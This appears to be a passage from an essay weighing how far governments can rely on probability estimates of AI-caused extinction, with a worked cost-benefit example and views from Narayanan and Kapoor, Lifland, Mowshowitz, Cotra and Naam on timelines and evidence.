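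Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be largely correct about the probability estimates. Nobody has validated an estimate of 10 per cent for extinction by AI, and nobody will be able to for a very long time. An official who uses that figure in a cost-benefit calculation is relying on something much weaker than an accident statistic. But an estimate of 0.1 per cent is just as unsupported, so their argument doesn't show that the risk is low.

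### Deciding before the evidence is in

People who accept the warnings reply that governments must decide whether to act before anyone can know whether the warnings are right. If the shortest timelines are correct, governments have little time to wait for better evidence. The NESS (2026), a site run by sceptics, considers objections to the exact date minor and asks whether adding 20 years to the scenario would make anyone feel much better.

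The reply is right that waiting is also a decision. A government that ignores the risk because the estimates are unreliable acts as if it had a reliable estimate close to zero. But it often doesn't need a precise estimate, because many decisions would be the same across a wide range of estimates. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. If the risk is 10 per cent, the measure prevents 1 per cent of the total loss on average. If the risk is 0.38 per cent, the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament, it prevents 0.038 per cent. The measure is worth taking on either estimate if it sacrifices 0.01 per cent of what is at stake, but only on the 10 per cent estimate if it sacrifices 0.1 per cent.

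The objection is therefore strong only against expensive precautions. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would be an expensive mistake if the danger were small, so the estimate's lack of support matters when judging their proposal.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher is less likely than not to arrive in 2027, and worries that some people have started to expect full superintelligence that year. He argues that a plan should work whether the crucial events come by then or later. This is sensible advice when nobody can yet check the forecast, and it rules out risking all of a movement's money or public trust on one date. A movement that asks for emergency measures because of a forecast for 2027 will find it harder to ask again in 2029.

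By anyone's estimate, better evidence about the first step would take little effort to gather. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who fears that superintelligence could be about a year away, says the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Naam, who thinks the alarming charts are wrong, asks Anthropic to publish the kind of data that OpenAI has released.
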